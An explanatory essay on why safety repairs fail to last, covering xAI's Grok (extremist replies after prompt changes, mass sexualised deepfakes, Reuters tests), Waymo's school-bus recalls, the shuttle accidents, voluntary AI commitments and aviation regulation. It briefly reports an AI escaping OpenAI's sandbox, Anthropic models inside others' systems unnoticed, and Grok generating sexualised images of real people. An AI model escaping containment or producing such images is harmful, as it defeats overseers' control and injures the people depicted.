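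The May promises had done little to prevent this. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompts xAI had published, so the public could not review it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* recommended automating the updates. xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the bot kept running until about three in the afternoon, California time, so monitoring around the clock did not stop it quickly. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the July update before it went live. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place.

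In both May and July, a change to Grok's instructions made it publish extremist claims to a large audience, but the underlying flaws differed. In May an individual bypassed the review process, while in July, according to xAI, an update restored forgotten text.

xAI's next repairs were narrower still. Grok 4, a new model released that week, searched the internet when somebody asked for its surname, and found the "MechaHitler" joke. When people asked for its opinion, it looked up Musk's. xAI added a line to the prompt for each problem, and later had to extend one of them, as Willison recorded in *14 posts tagged "grok"*. He also quoted an objection by another programmer, Ian Bicking, that nobody can push other companies' models into racism by adjusting a system prompt. If Bicking is right, the lines that xAI found were only a trigger, and the deeper fault lay in how xAI trained and tested Grok.

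The failure of early 2026 was different. In December 2025 xAI built its image editor into X, and users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Nobody had tampered with a prompt, and none of xAI's 2025 promises covered images, so this failure did not repeat an earlier flaw, route or behaviour, though it may have had the same cause. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and that X's own safety staff had repeatedly warned managers about sexual images of children and celebrities.

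X made a new promise on 14 January 2026. According to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), the company said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

Nine Reuters reporters then gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The drop from 82% to 67% is small enough to be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused near-identical requests. X's measure had stopped the flood of images from Grok's public account on X, but the chatbot still made them in private. In June, an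 investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

### Waymo

On 22 September 2025, one of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm, the folding sign that tells traffic to wait. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software that Waymo began releasing on 20 August.

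On 5 November Waymo assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that software updates had stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses. Its cars did so five more times within about three weeks, once while a student was still crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo told the district on 17 November that it had fixed the fault, but it received its twentieth citation of the school year on 1 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall four days later but refused to suspend service near schools because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

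The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo, it involved no new repair, because every affected car had already received the update in November. In December Waymo tested its software around the district's buses. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, as Ekbatani reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

One of these, on 12 January, had a new cause. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus with flashing lights, then asked a remote human assistant whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, sets out the sequence from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software fix for cars that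 set off too early could not have prevented this, even though the failure was the same for the children boarding the bus.

Another violation followed on 25 March. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a recall query into the vehicles and noted that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, although school buses hardly run during the summer holidays, which make up part of that period.

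A similar sequence happened on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In November several Waymo cars entered a closed construction area, and one tried to drive around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

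Waymo's overall safety record is still very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo, when announcing the school-bus recall, also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

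A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still repeat a particular failure, because a rare fault barely changes the average. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over a certain distance and a driverless fleet injures 18. If the fleet also hit one child beside a school bus over that distance, the total would be 19, and the company could still report 81% fewer injuries. Waymo's cars may even be better than people at stopping for buses. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus. But Waymo had told the district that it had solved the problem, which is a different promise from being safer than the average driver.

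### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because a rubber seal, stiffened by the cold, did not close the gap. Engineers had seen damage to these seals as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected, and the people who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute.

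A presidential commission led by William Rogers called for a new joint and for a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA. NASA redesigned the joint, set up the office and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. The new joint worked on all 110 remaining shuttle flights.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The foam had nothing to do with the booster joint, but much else resembled the earlier accident. Foam had fallen off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three requests for images of the wing, but managers obtained none.

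The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that "the causes of the institutional failure responsible for Challenger have not been fixed". NASA had created a safety office, but it had little direct authority over the shuttle programme, and many safety staff depended for their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described the underlying habit, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time a known defect causes no disaster, people take this as evidence that the defect is acceptable.

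The investigation board supported its finding about "culture" by comparing particular decisions in the two shuttle accidents, such as how managers classified earlier damage and what they demanded from worried engineers. In both accidents, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the rules required managers to show that it was safe. These comparisons make the board's case stronger than one based only on missed warnings and tight schedules, which every large organisation has and which would let a board blame "culture" for almost any accident.

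### Why the repairs did not last

NASA, xAI and Waymo each repaired the thing that had just failed, and OpenAI did the same on 6 July 2026 when it closed one route out of its sandbox. This is understandable, because the last failure leaves evidence, the public wants an answer, and an engineer can show that the repair works, whereas nobody can point to the next failure in the class. Besides its recalls over school buses and construction zones, Waymo has issued recalls over gates and chains (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025) and over a flooded road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Each recall may well have made the cars safer, but each dealt with one kind of scene. A broader promise would cover how a car behaves when it meets something on the road that it cannot interpret.

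Attention also fades sooner than commercial or political pressure. After Challenger, NASA accepted a 32-month gap in shuttle flights. But by 2002 its managers were working towards a fixed date, 19 February 2004, for launching a section of the International Space Station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it. At xAI the pressure barely eased. Musk had been promoting a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to Grok, and in the first weeks of January 2026, at the height of the scandal, daily downloads of the app were 72% higher than a month before, Siddiqui and colleagues report. A company has only a weak commercial reason to prevent another failure if the last one brought in new customers. Waymo had a better argument for carrying on. If its cars are safer than human drivers, taking them off the road for several hours a day could cause more injuries than it prevents,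 though the district's request covered only the hours when children were at the roadside.

In most of these cases somebody had noticed the danger. Booster engineers knew about the seals, and a June 2025 post on X about Grok undressing women had more than 27 million views. X's safety staff passed on their concerns, but two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that they found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. Merging the two products later made things worse, because X's filters compared uploads with a database of known illegal images and could not detect one that Grok had just created. None of these organisations had a person who had to receive warnings and could stop the work, so collecting more warnings would have helped little.

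A repair also protects only the system that engineers tested it on. The school-bus fault arrived with a routine software release, and xAI's July failure came from an update that revived old text. Safety procedures can also fall behind changes to a system. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X has produced three reports, and none assessed Grok, even though the chatbot was part of the site, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X could not lawfully leave Grok out. The European Commission has been investigating since January and may or may not agree. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its own case the same month and had reached no finding by mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet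 Unlimited Company* (2026). Meanwhile, X could keep filing reports that did not cover the whole site.

### When the promise itself changes

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as outside testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 against a detailed rubric. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

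These figures measure what companies have disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score nothing for it. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons not to publish details. But secrecy cannot explain the whole gap, since many of the other commitments were about disclosure.

Deadlines have slipped too. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed the 10 May deadline, as the Midas Project, a group that tracks such promises, pointed out. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt happened four days later. xAI published the revised framework in August.

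Anthropic is the clearest example of a company withdrawing a promise. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone while competitors went ahead would help nobody. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right, in April 2025, to relax its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

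Kaplan's argument has some merit. If a careful company pauses and careless ones do not, the most advanced systems will come from the careless ones. Anthropic also announced the change openly and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, which is much better than ignoring the old policy. But competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. People who relied on the original wording learned that the promise would last only until the company judged that it no longer made sense.

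### The promises nobody writes about

All of this evidence comes from failures, so it makes promises look worse than they are. Reporters cover a school-bus violation after a recall, but they don't cover each month in which Waymo's cars hit no gates or chains. If cases are collected because a failure followed a promise, every promise in the collection will have failed.

A fairer estimate of how often promises are kept comes from listing promises and tracking each one. The study of the White House commitments did this, as did a study that found Latin American governments had at least partly carried out most truth commission recommendations. Both results are mixed, which is better than news coverage would lead readers to expect. US car and equipment makers file close to a thousand safety recalls a year, and NHTSA reopens only a small fraction of them, so most of the repairs probably work. The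 repair to the shuttle's booster joint also worked, though few people remember it as a kept promise.

There is also a bias the other way, because journalists can write only about recurrences that somebody has noticed. Stop-arm cameras on Austin's school buses recorded violations by Waymo's cars, and a district without cameras would have had fewer to report. Anthropic's models had been inside other organisations' systems for months before anybody knew. Nobody can say which of the two biases is larger for AI, because companies do not publish lists of the incidents after which they promised a fix.

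The histories of Grok, Waymo and the shuttle therefore cannot show how often guarantees fail, but they are better evidence of how, because in each case investigators or outsiders could compare the promise with what happened next.

### What aviation did differently

Commercial aviation has made failures much rarer over several decades. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger boarding a flight somewhere in the world had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack from 1968 to 1977, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance from 2018 to 2022, about 39 times lower. In the United States, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% in the ten years to 2008, while airlines, manufacturers and regulators were using shared accident data to choose which dangers to tackle first.

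Better engines, radar, weather forecasts and flight simulators all contributed, so rules explain only part of the improvement. One pair of accidents isolates the effect of making a repair compulsory fairly well. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Ontario, and the crew landed safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have issued an airworthiness directive, a legal order to fix every aircraft of the type, but its head accepted the manufacturer's promise to arrange the repairs itself. In March 1974 the same kind of door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's records listed the repair as complete, but nobody had finished it. The FAA then made the changes compulsory, and no DC-10 crashed for that reason again.

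Legal orders can also be too narrow. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the aircraft pushed its own nose down. The order left the software that caused this in place, and a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people. Regulators can overlook warnings too. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA had not acted on data it already had, in which the NTSB found more than 15,000 occasions in a little over three years when airliners and helicopters near that airport came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other.

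Even so, those are the exceptions in an industry with tens of millions of flights a year. AI companies lack most of the conditions behind its record:

| Condition | Airlines | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a repair | The regulator can order it for every aircraft of a type | Usually the company |
| Who investigates | A public body separate from the airline and the regulator | The company, or outsiders it invites |
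| Whether failures are visible | A crash is almost impossible to hide | Nobody may notice for months |
| Whether the number of chances to fail is known | Authorities count flights | Companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents attempt |
| How fast the product changes | An aircraft type flies for decades, and major changes need approval | A new model every few months |

Lawmakers could let a regulator order a repair at every company with the same fault, give investigators the right to enter company premises, and require companies to count agent runs as airlines count flights. The speed at which AI models change is harder to deal with. The DC-10 had the same door in 1974 as in 1972, so one order could cover the whole fleet, but a company might replace an AI model before an order to repair it takes effect.

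Aviation's progress took about fifty years, and regulators learned much of what they know from crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time. That way of learning is tolerable only if a single failure cannot do much more damage than a plane crash.
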